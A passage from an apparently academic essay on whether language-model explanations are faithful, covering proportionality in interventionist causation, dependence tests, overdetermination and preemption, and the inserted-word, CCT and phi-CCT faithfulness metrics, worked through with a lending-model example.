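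Conditional irrelevance sometimes fails. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect many psychological phenomena even when we hold the psychological facts fixed. If so, an explanation that includes both would be better than a purely psychological one. When conditional irrelevance holds, we can stop at the coarser description, but a more detailed one isn't wrong.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

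Proportionality appealed to philosophers partly because it seemed to show why coarse explanations in biology or psychology can be better than finer physical ones. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argued that Woodward's earlier proportionality criterion, (P), does not pick out the right level of description.

She begins with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect. The variable with the values red and not red does equally well, so (P) gives no reason to prefer it.

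A defender could reply that a good variable should cover all the possibilities, whereas this one leaves out crimson and green. Franklin-Hall answers that the criterion would then favour causes that are too broad. If the pigeon would also peck when someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain, then "a red target, food, tickling or brain stimulation" covers more possibilities than "a red target". It should therefore be the better explanation, yet it gives very little information about what happened. Similarly, an ecologist who explains a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers would instead have to cite "foxes, a flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake".

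Requiring stability doesn't rule out the long list. The list does depend on more background conditions, since the red target works only if there is light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell. But someone could write these conditions into the list, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. With every condition included, the list would hold whatever the background, and it would also satisfy (P) and cover every possibility. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists are too generous about what counts as a variable and need a further restriction, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests, such as what we can control.

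### Two replies

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) replies that "red" and the long list add different kinds of possibility. Scarlet, crimson and cyan are alternatives, because a target can be only one of them, whereas the target's colour and the tickling are distinct circumstances that can occur in any combination.

On Blanchard's view, the purpose of explaining an event is to identify interventions that would have changed it. "Red" gives us all the information in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and also covers crimson and green. From "red" we also learn that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. We cannot learn this from the long list, because it leaves open the possibility that someone was tickling the pigeon. The list even suggests that stopping the tickling might have prevented the peck, although nobody was tickling the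 pigeon.

Blanchard therefore uses two principles. One favours explanations that cover more alternatives, so "red" is better than "scarlet". The other favours explanations that leave out distinct factors that made no difference on the occasion, so "red" is also better than the list. In the lending model, "a listed postcode or a guarantor" correctly states what the lender requires. But if an applicant has a listed postcode and no guarantor, only the postcode made the difference between approval and refusal, so by the second principle, citing the postcode alone explains that approval better.

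Woodward replies that (P\*) compares claims with one another, so the scarlet-or-cyan claim loses to the red one because it omits more. The long list's fault is that it merges several variables into one. A blindfold would stop the target's colour from affecting the pigeon, but tickling would still have its effect. We can represent this only with separate variables. Woodward is mainly concerned with general claims about what makes the pigeon peck, and Blanchard with explanations of a single peck. Blanchard considers the two replies compatible.

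These replies deal with Franklin-Hall's main examples but leave several questions open. Both rely on a distinction between separate variables and different values of one variable. Woodward's test for separate variables is whether every combination of their values is logically possible, but he gives no general account of when merging variables is a good idea. There is also disagreement about whether "red" is better than the exact shade together with a complete rule. They tie under (P\*), but Blanchard is not convinced that we should give up the preference for "red".

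Philosophers also disagree about how much information a good explanation may discard. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than the others to cause lung cancer. A variable that distinguishes the brands captures more of the dependence, so proportionality favours it. But someone who wants to avoid cancer may reasonably care only about whether to smoke. Kinney and Lombrozo think the acceptable loss of information may depend on a person's aims, whereas Woodward does not want proportionality to depend on individual interests.

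### Putting a number on proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, propose a measure based on information theory. For a cause X and an effect Y, it is

NVI = [H(Y | X) + H(X | Y)] / H(X, Y)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know how an intervention has set the cause. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the cause and effect together. The result lies between 0 and 1. A lower value means a more proportional cause, and 0 means that causes and effects match one to one.

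Suppose an experimenter shows the pigeon scarlet, crimson, cyan and green targets equally often. It pecks at the first two.

| Cause variable | Uncertainty about the peck, given the cause | Uncertainty about the cause, given the peck | Joint uncertainty | NVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact colour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 |

In the second row, the exact colour determines whether the pigeon pecks, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty about the pecking. If we know only whether it pecked, two colours are still equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The joint uncertainty is 2 bits because there are four equally likely colours, and 1 divided by 2 is 0.5.

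The measure gives the expected order, but it doesn't resolve Franklin-Hall's objection. If the experimenter used only scarlet and cyan targets, the scarlet-or-cyan variable would get a perfect 0. The measure also scores the exact colour worse than "red", as Woodward's older criterion, (P), does. Kinney and Lombrozo discuss another measure, from Pocheville and colleagues, which averages how much information interventions on the cause give about the effect. By that measure "red" and the exact colour tie at 1 bit, as they would under (P\*).

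Gebharter and Eronen also show that the best level depends on how finely we describe the effect. In one of their examples, a cause has four detailed states, which fall into two coarse ones. When the effect has two states, the coarse cause scores 0 and the detailed one 0.5. When the effect has four states, the scores swap. They conclude that we cannot know in advance whether a coarser cause will be more proportional. They also conclude, to their surprise, that proportionality does not help settle whether higher-level causes have any independence from lower-level ones.

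### "Blue", "a colour word" and "the wording"

The same question of detail arises for a model's explanations. Suppose a model labels an office message "design" if it contains a colour word and "general" if it does not. The message is "Please send the blue folder", so the decision D is "design". Here are three possible explanations, and what each becomes after an edit that changes D to "general".

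| Cited reason | E for the original message | E after D changes |
|---|---|---|
| The word "blue" | "It contains the word 'blue'." | "It does not contain the word 'blue'." |
| A colour word | "It contains a colour word." | "It does not contain a colour word." |
| The wording | "The wording suits design." | "The wording does not suit design." |

If a researcher replaces "blue" with "large" or "heavy", or deletes the word, D changes and so do all three explanations. The explanations therefore all pass a dependence test on every edit to this message that changes the decision.

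Only "a colour word" meets both of Yablo's conditions. The decision did not require "blue", because "red" would have produced the same label. Having some wording was not enough, because "Please send the large folder" also has wording and the model labels it "general". If "blue", "red", "large" and "heavy" are equally common in that position, the figures are the same as for the pigeon, with 0 for whether the word is a colour word and 0.79 for whether it is "blue".

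Edits that leave the decision unchanged can reveal that a cited cause is too detailed. Replacing "blue" with "red" removes the first cited reason, and replacing "Please" with "Kindly" changes the wording, but neither edit changes the decision. A researcher who examines only the cases where the decision changed will discard both results. Experiments that vary a whole concept, and not just one word, are better suited to finding the right level of detail.

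The right level of detail could vary with the decision. If the model were choosing between separate labels for "blue design" and "red design", "a colour word" would be too coarse to explain its choice, and "blue" would be about right.

### Unfaithful or less informative?

There is a good case for calling "because of the word 'blue'" faithful. The word did bring about the decision, and it is causally relevant by (M\*). In Woodward's terms, the explanation is incomplete rather than false. If the model added that any other colour word would have had the same effect, the explanation would be complete, just as the picture's exact weight is a complete explanation when we also know the hook's limit. On this view, the model cites the actual reason but describes it too narrowly.

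The case against citing "blue" is that people may draw false conclusions from it. A user who wants the label "general" might change "blue" to "red" and be surprised when the label stays the same. As Blanchard notes, Woodward suggested in earlier work that the default reading of "because it was scarlet" is "because it was scarlet rather than not scarlet", which wrongly implies that any other colour would have changed the outcome. If we read the claim about "blue" the same way, it also fails (M\*\*), because some replacements leave the decision unchanged. It would fall short of Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness too, which requires a correct account of how the causal factors worked. How readers interpret such claims is an empirical question, and Woodward wrote in *Proportionality* that there did not seem to be any experiments on how people judge the red and scarlet claims.

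Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on the contrast it conveys. "It was 'blue' rather than 'large'" is true but incomplete. "It was 'blue' rather than any other word" is false, so an explanation that conveys it is unfaithful. If "the wording" means only that the label depends in some way on the words, it is true but tells the user almost nothing. It could also mean that any change of words would have changed the label, which is false.

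These faults differ from citing something that had no influence. "Because the sender was polite" would be unfaithful whatever the contrast, since politeness makes no difference to this model. A researcher who gives each explanation a single faithfulness score may put "blue" and "polite" in the same category, even though only "blue" points to the word that caused the decision.

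## Why dependence on the decision does not establish faithfulness

A faithfulness test should distinguish an explanation that cites "blue" from one that cites the sender's politeness. A dependence test cannot do this reliably, because the explanation E can change with the decision D under several causal structures, and in some of them the actual reason does not directly influence E.

### Four structures with the same result

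Suppose a lender replaces its simple lending model with a language model that follows the same rule, approving anyone with a listed postcode, a guarantor or both. A researcher takes an applicant with a listed postcode and no guarantor and swaps the postcode for an unlisted one. The decision changes from "approve" to "refuse", and the explanation changes too. At least four causal structures would produce both changes.

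- **The reason drives both D and E.** The postcode determines the decision and also influences the explanation directly. This is causal access. The explanation may still be false, because the postcode can influence the text without appearing in it.
- **The reason drives D, and D drives E.** The postcode determines the decision, and the model then writes something that suits an approval or a refusal. It can name the right reason only by guessing, since an approval could equally have come from a guarantor.
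- **The input drives D and E by separate routes.** The decision depends on whether the postcode is on the list. The explanation depends on how wealthy the neighbourhood sounds, which plays no part in the decision. The researcher's edit happens to change both.
- **E drives D.** The model writes its reasons first and decides on the strength of what it has written. The new postcode leads it to write "income is too low", and the refusal follows from that sentence. The sentence did cause the refusal, but it leaves out the postcode, which caused the sentence.

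A real model may combine these structures. Cheah and colleagues describe the general case with two equations, which in the letters used here are:

D = f(X, U)

E = g(X, D, V)

X is the prompt, and U and V stand for everything else that affects the decision and the explanation. The prompt appears in both equations, so it can affect the explanation directly as well as through the decision. If g does not depend on X, the system is a decision-only explainer. If g does not depend on D, the decision has no influence on the explanation, but the two may still change together when the prompt changes.

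The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how the philosopher David Lewis excluded what he called backtracking arguments from his account of causation. These arguments work backwards from an effect to its cause and then forwards to another effect. As with the barometer and the storm, someone might argue this way that if this applicant had been refused, the postcode would not have been on the list, and so the explanation would have been different. Lewis asked instead what would have followed if the first effect had been absent while everything before it stayed the same. Here, that means asking what the model would have written if the decision had been "refuse" and the postcode had still been on the list.

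### The dilemma about changing the decision

A researcher can change the decision, D, by editing the prompt or by replacing D directly. Neither method supports the conclusion that the explanation is faithful.

In an example from Cheah and colleagues, a prompt reports that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether Jordan did so to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful". The researcher then inserts the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model answers "to take credit" and explains that secrecy suggests concealment. The inserted word is the only controlled difference between the two prompts, so it caused both changes. But the change in the decision may not have caused the change in the explanation. The model might have commented on such a conspicuous word whatever it decided, so the edit is not an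 intervention on D with respect to E.

Replacing the decision avoids this problem. The researcher leaves the prompt unchanged, overwrites "approve" with "refuse" and asks for an explanation. If the explanation changes, the decision influences it. But a decision-only explainer would also change its explanation, because the decision is the only information it has.

It is also unclear what a faithful explanation would be after such a replacement. The researcher inserted the word "refuse", so nothing about the applicant caused it. An explainer with access to the actual reason might continue to cite the listed postcode, or object that the application should have been approved. If it gives a new reason for the refusal, that reason is false, but the explanation passes the test because it changed.

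| Causal structure | Effect on E when a prompt edit changes D | Effect on E when a researcher replaces D alone |
|---|---|---|
| The reason drives both D and E | changes | none |
| The reason drives D, and D drives E | changes | changes |
| The input drives D and E by separate routes | changes, if the edit affects both routes | none |
| E drives D | changes | none, because E came first |

Passing both experiments doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The only structure in the table that passes both is the one where the explainer works from the decision. A mixed system, which uses both the decision and the actual reason, could also pass, but the results would not distinguish it from a decision-only explainer. To find out whether the actual reason has its own influence on E, a researcher must change the reason while keeping the decision the same.

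### Three explainers for the lending model

We can check this case by case in the lending model because we know its rule. Suppose we attach three explainers to it. The first is the decision-only explainer, which cites sufficient or insufficient income. The second, a postcode explainer, also receives only the decision, but it writes "the postcode is on our list" or "the postcode is not on our list". The third receives the application and the rule. It cites the postcode, the guarantor, both ("either would have been enough") or the lack of both, depending on the case.

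Applicants differ in whether they have a listed postcode and whether they have a guarantor, which gives four kinds of applicant and six possible comparisons between them. For each comparison, the table shows how the decision and the text written by each of the three explainers change.

| Comparison | Decision | Decision-only explainer | Postcode explainer | Explainer that reads the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
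| Postcode only → neither | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Guarantor only → neither | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Both → neither | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Postcode only → guarantor only | same | same | same | changes |
| Both → postcode only | same | same | same | changes |
| Both → guarantor only | same | same | same | changes |

A dependence test uses only the first three rows, where the decision changes. All three explainers pass every time. Yet the decision-only explainer is wrong about all four kinds of applicant, because the model never uses income.

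The difference appears in the fourth row. An applicant with a listed postcode and no guarantor gets the loan because of the postcode, while one with a guarantor and no listed postcode gets it because of the guarantor. The reasons differ, but the decision-only explainer writes "income is sufficient" for both applicants because it receives the same input, "approve".

The postcode explainer is sometimes right. Suppose no approved applicant has both a listed postcode and a guarantor. In a town where 90 of 100 approved applicants have a listed postcode and 10 have a guarantor, it gives the actual reason for 90 approvals. In a town where those numbers are reversed, it gives the actual reason for only 10. The explainer works identically in both towns and always passes the dependence test, but its accuracy depends on who applies.

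When a lender refuses an application, the mistake can have legal consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that creditors in the United States who turn down an applicant must send a notice listing the "principal reasons", and that these must accurately reflect the basis of the decision. An applicant who reads "income is too low" may spend a year trying to earn more, even though a higher income would make no difference to this lender and finding a guarantor would have been enough.

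The fourth row also conflicts with the prediction assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests. From it they derive the rule that explanations are unfaithful if they differ when the inputs and decisions are similar. Two otherwise identical applicants, one with a listed postcode and the other with a guarantor, could count as similar inputs, and they receive the same decision. The explainer that correctly gives them different reasons would then count as unfaithful under the rule, while the one that cites income to both would not.

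A comparison like the one in the fourth row is possible with a real language model. Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at one wrong option and changed which wrong option the expert had supposedly endorsed, so a change in the answer could not have caused any change in the explanation. But as Eftekharizadeh acknowledges, the edit also changed the expert from agreeing with the answer to disagreeing with it. The explanation might have changed because of that disagreement, regardless of which option the expert had named.

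### How much a pass should change one's mind

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, addresses a related problem, the use of language models to explain people's decisions. Wang argues that an evaluation has not isolated explanation if a weaker system could also pass it. Wang's examples of weaker systems include a generator that receives the decision and then writes reasons for it. A study needs to rule out only the rivals that its own design makes plausible. A dependence test makes this generator a plausible rival, because an explainer scores better on the test by responding to the decision.

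Bayes' theorem puts this in numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an explainer uses the actual reason or works from the decision alone, so that each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose also that either kind of explainer would pass the dependence test 90 per cent of the time. These rates are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. After a pass, the probability that the explainer uses the actual reason is

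(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The researcher has learned nothing about which kind of explainer it is. The probability is still 0.5 after ten passes or ten thousand.

Now suppose that the researcher instead keeps the decision fixed, changes the actual reason and looks for a matching change in the explanation. An explainer that uses the reason still passes 90 per cent of the time, while a decision-only explainer passes only 10 per cent of the time, when it happens to vary its wording in the right way. After one pass, the probability becomes

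(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second pass, if independent of the first, raises the probability that the explanation is faithful to about 0.99. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the pass rates for faithful and unfaithful explanations, which is 9 in this test and 1 in the dependence test.

Passing the test can even lower the probability that an explainer is faithful. When a researcher replaces the decision, an explainer that uses the actual reason may often keep giving the same explanation. Suppose it changes its explanation 30 per cent of the time, while an explainer that uses only the decision does so 90 per cent of the time. A changed explanation then lowers the probability that the explainer uses the actual reason from 0.5 to 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

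### When a true reason seems to make no difference

The explanations discussed so far are false but pass the dependence test. A true explanation can also fail a related test, in which a researcher removes the reason it cites and checks whether the decision changes.

Suppose an applicant has a listed postcode and a guarantor, either of which is enough for approval. If the researcher removes the postcode from the list, the loan is still approved because of the guarantor, and if the researcher removes the guarantor instead, it is still approved because of the postcode. Neither edit changes the decision, so judged by these edits alone, neither fact matters. The plain dependence test also can't be applied, because there is no change in the decision to compare with the explanation.

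Philosophers call this overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Lewis himself thought such cases were poor tests of a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgements about them.

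Mueller is concerned about researchers who look for causes inside a network by switching off one component at a time. Suppose that two neurons each add 3 to a signal, which then passes through the logistic function, a curve that flattens out near 1. With both neurons active, the output is 0.998. With one switched off it is 0.953, and with both switched off it is 0.5. Switching off a single neuron lowers the output by less than 0.05, so a researcher might dismiss both neurons, although together they account for nearly half the output. Mueller acknowledges that in 2024 nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push a network towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected by itself.

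Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause that handles such cases. As Halpern explains in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2018), it lets a researcher change some other facts before testing the suspected cause. To test Billy's throw, we suppose that Suzy did not throw, and then the bottle breaks only if Billy throws. To test the postcode, we remove the guarantor, and then the loan depends on the postcode. To prevent abuse of this freedom, the definition also requires that restoring the suspected cause bring back the outcome, even if we make only some of the other changes or return facts on the causal path to their original values. The postcode and the guarantor both qualify as causes, but income doesn't, because it makes no difference under any combination of postcode and guarantor. The definition therefore separates a redundant cause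 from an irrelevant fact, which the one-at-a-time test could not do.

Two widely used measures of faithfulness differ on exactly this point. Shanklin and colleagues discuss them for explanations that select parts of the input. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's score falls when a researcher deletes the cited parts, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when the researcher keeps only those parts. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. For an applicant with both a listed postcode and a guarantor, with approval scored as 1 and refusal as 0, the results are:

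| Cited reason | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode and guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |

Citing the postcode scores no better than citing income on comprehensiveness, but it scores perfectly on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They do not treat this as a measurement error, since the general idea of faithfulness leaves open which comparisons should count. Mueller similarly advises researchers studying networks to switch on inactive components as well as switching off active ones, and to test some of them in combination.

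### Backup causes and broken chains

In preemption, unlike overdetermination, one cause prevents another from acting by acting first. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis concluded that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

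Suppose our lender checks the postcode first and looks for a guarantor only if the postcode is not on the list. When an applicant has both a listed postcode and a guarantor, this lender approves the loan because of the postcode, without looking for a guarantor. A second lender that checks in the opposite order would make the same decision about every applicant, but it would approve this one because of the guarantor. Faithful explanations from the two lenders would differ, but no experiment that only changes applications and records decisions could tell them apart.

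This also shows how much a verdict about causes can depend on the model's variables. If the model contains only the postcode, the guarantor and the decision, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts both facts as causes. If we add a variable for whether the lender looked for and found a guarantor, the guarantor no longer counts as a cause for the lender that checks postcodes first, because that variable was 0 when the lender approved the loan. Halpern shows that adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause in this way, and argues that the more detailed model is often the one that matches people's judgements.

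Researchers had already found preemption in language models when Mueller wrote. Some attention heads, which are components that move information between words, act as backups and take over when a researcher disables the main heads. Disabling a backup head while the main heads still work would not reveal its role. Geneticists have the same problem with backup genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold the backup gene inactive while they vary the main one, then disable the main gene and vary the backup.

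Lewis's own solution was to trace a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-air, since by then the second assassin has already held back, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim. Lewis counted the first event in such a chain as a cause of the last, which makes causation transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Dependence itself is not transitive. Mueller takes a counterexample from Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001), which credits it to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

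Dependence can fail to carry over from a reason to an explanation in the same way. Suppose a lender can approve a loan at a low interest rate, approve it at a high rate, or refuse it. For a certain applicant, the postcode affects only the rate. The explainer writes one sentence for all approvals and another for refusals. One experiment would show that the decision depends on the postcode, and a second that the explanation depends on the decision. It would be wrong to conclude from these results that the explanation depends on the postcode, since it is the same at either rate.

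Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which the combination is valid. Every route from the first variable to the last must pass through the middle one, and the first must be able to produce every value of the middle one. The original lending model with its decision-only explainer meets both conditions when the applicant has no guarantor. The postcode affects the explanation only through the decision, and the postcode alone can make the decision "approve" or "refuse". The explanation therefore depends on the postcode, the actual reason, even though it mentions only income. Because this influence runs entirely through the decision, it does not amount to causal access.

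### The test as a necessary check

The best defence of the dependence test presents it only as a "necessary sanity check", which is what Wiegreffe and colleagues call their experiments. They studied a model trained on human-written examples to produce answers and explanations together. Their reason for the check is that a large model could learn to give good answers and human-like explanations without the two tasks sharing any information.

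A dependence test can catch real faults. If a lender refuses an applicant and the explanation still reads "income is sufficient", or if every applicant receives the sentence "we have carefully considered your circumstances", the test will expose the problem, and running it takes little effort and no access to the network.

Suppose an explainer is equally likely to use the actual reason for a decision, to work from the decision alone, or to produce text unconnected to the decision. Suppose also that the first two kinds pass the test 90 per cent of the time and the third passes 10 per cent of the time. A single pass raises the probability that the explainer uses the actual reason from 0.33 to 0.47. The test therefore provides some evidence, but only by making unconnected text less likely. More passes push the probability towards 0.5 but never beyond it, because an explainer that works from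 the decision alone passes just as often.

Even as a necessary condition for faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation change with the decision has exceptions. An explainer might give every applicant the whole rule: "we lend to applicants who have a listed postcode, a guarantor or both, and to nobody else". This correctly describes what the decision depends on, whether the applicant is approved or refused, but it fails the requirement because it stays the same when the decision changes. The requirement is more reasonable for explanations that cite the particular facts behind one decision, provided that the decision changed because those facts did.

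That proviso fails when a researcher replaces the decision by hand, and it can also fail because language models often choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model approves a borderline applicant with a listed postcode six times out of ten, but would do so only once in ten if the postcode were not listed. Lewis extended his theory to such cases by counting something as a cause if the chance of the effect would have been much lower without it, so the postcode is a cause whenever this applicant is approved. The model could approve the application on one run and refuse it on the next, with no change in the applicant. A faithful explainer could say both times that the postcode favoured approval and that the outcome was partly chance. An explainer that cites a sufficient income on the first run and an insufficient one on the second would pass the dependence test, even though the income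 had not changed.

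## Tests that change the input: noise and inserted words

Most dependence tests change the decision, D, by changing the model's input. An early example is Wiegreffe and colleagues' noise experiment on T5, a small language model. Like other language models, T5 converts each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The researchers added random numbers from a normal distribution to the embeddings and increased the variance of this noise in steps.

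In one example, the model had to choose what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends: "have fun", "tasty" or "indigestion". Up to a noise variance of 15, it answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it repeated "a indigestion" over and over.

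To find out whether this was typical, the researchers tracked the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations over whole datasets. They scored quality by how much the explanations helped a second model find the correct answers. On CoS-E, the common-sense question set that includes the hamburger example, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. They call this tendency of accuracy and explanation quality to fall at similar noise levels robustness equivalence. They drew the same conclusion from a later version of CoS-E and from e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

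The answers and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise, but this is weak evidence that they are connected, because the noise is a common cause. Both start from the same damaged embeddings, so they would fail at about the same level even if the network computed them separately. If the model had also been trained to translate each question into German, the translations would probably have broken down at a similar point, and that wouldn't show that they explained the answers. If the explanations had stayed intact while the answers broke down, we would have good reason to think that the two were unconnected.

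Their second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words. They calculated how much a tiny change in each input word's embedding would affect the model's score for its answer. They then hid the most important 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words, retrained the model on what remained and measured how much the explanations worsened. They also did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation and measuring accuracy. In both cases, hiding the important words reduced performance more than hiding random ones.

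This result is more specific than the first, since the two outputs could have relied on different words. But we would expect the same result from two separate processes that read the same question. Without "hamburger" and "friends", a model can neither answer the question nor write a sensible sentence about it. Passing either test is at most necessary for faithfulness, because neither tests whether the explanation names the actual reason.

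### Inserting a word that changes the decision

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test what the explanation says. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and look for cases where the decision changes. The insertion made a difference in those cases, so they expect the new explanation to mention it. If it doesn't, the explanation fails the test.

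In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair neutral and explains, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers change the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changes to contradiction, which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

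The same explanation would have passed a plain dependence test, because it changed when the decision changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", and each version suited its label.

In interventionist terms, inserting "blue" is an intervention on the word's presence with respect to D, and it shows that the word is causally relevant to D by (M\*). It is not an intervention on D with respect to E, but the test doesn't require one. The test establishes one actual reason for the decision and checks whether E mentions it. A decision-only explainer has no access to the input and could name the right word only by luck, so the inserted-word test is considerably better than the plain dependence test at catching such explainers.

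Atanasova and colleagues searched for suitable words by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and by training a second T5 model to suggest words that would push the first model towards a different label. They tested four versions of the explaining model, which differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written to fit a given answer. These are the highest totals they found on each dataset. ComVE consists of pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense.

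| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed D | Share of these where E omitted the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% |
| ComVE | 61.80% | 83.98% | 51.90% |
| CoS-E | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |

The total is the first percentage multiplied by the second. Atanasova and colleagues stress that it does not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. They tried only four positions and four candidate words per position with each method, and a longer search could raise the totals without any change in the model.

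They also admit that an edit may redirect the model to other words. Inserting "blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", and the label might then have depended on "tall". They think this is rare, especially with insertions rather than deletions, and that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway because inserting it changed the decision. Under interventionist theory, they are right that the inserted word was a cause, even if it worked through another word. But if "tall" also affected the label, an explanation that cited "tall" and not "blue" gave one real cause and left out another. That makes it unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires every factor that made a real difference, but only incomplete by a looser one. The test does not check whether "tall" had any influence, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model invented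 its reason.

A second test in the same paper turns the reason given in the explanation into a new input and checks whether the model makes the same decision. In one case the model had labelled a pair neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, and it answered "entailment". At most 9.7 per cent of e-SNLI explanations failed this test, although the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of them. On ComVE, up to 40.3 per cent failed.

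### Correlating mentions with influence

An explainer can pass the inserted-word test every time by copying out the whole input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and argue that a useful explanation must also leave out words that made no difference. They also object that the test treats influence as all or nothing. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent counts as influential, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

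Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), uses every insertion, including those that leave the decision unchanged. It measures a word's influence by the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of decision x before and after the insertion, and the sum covers all possible decisions. M is 1 if the new explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions:

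CCT = corr(M, TVD)

In one example, the premise says that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Meta's Llama 2 70B gave neutral a probability of 75.0 per cent and contradiction 23.6 per cent. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, neutral fell to 4.9 per cent and contradiction rose to 94.4 per cent, while entailment stayed at 0.1 per cent. The TVD is half the sum of 0.701 and 0.708, or about 0.70. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word, so M is 1 and this insertion raises the correlation. In another example, the explanation repeated the inserted word "badly" even though it had shifted the probabilities by only 0.02, and a mention like that lowers the correlation.

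The two tests can give very different results for the same explanations. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted the inserted word in only 24.1 per cent of the cases where the decision changed, its best result on the three datasets. But its CCT score there was 0.083, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. Its ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had mattered.

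CCT requires the probability of every possible answer, which companies do not always reveal. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore proposed a simpler version, phi-CCT. It replaces the TVD with I, which is 1 if the word changed the decision and 0 if it didn't:

phi-CCT = corr(M, I)

With only two values for each variable, we can calculate the score from four counts.

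| | E mentions the word | E omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed D | a | b |
| Word did not change D | c | d |

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the decision. Two explainers each mention 80 of these 100 words, but the first mentions 180 of the other 900 and the second mentions 720. Both omit 20 influential words, so the inserted-word test gives them the same score. The first explainer's phi-CCT score is 0.41, while the second's is 0 because it mentions 80 per cent of words whether or not they change the decision. In practice, phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in CCT scores, and the inserted-word test accounted for 9 per cent.

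### What a positive correlation can come from

Siegel and colleagues also call a metric α-gameable if some model could score α on it with no statistical dependence between what its explanations mention and what influenced its decisions. They prove that the inserted-word test is 1-gameable, so a model could get a perfect score without any such dependence. CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable, so an expected score above zero on either one requires the explanations to carry some information about which words mattered.

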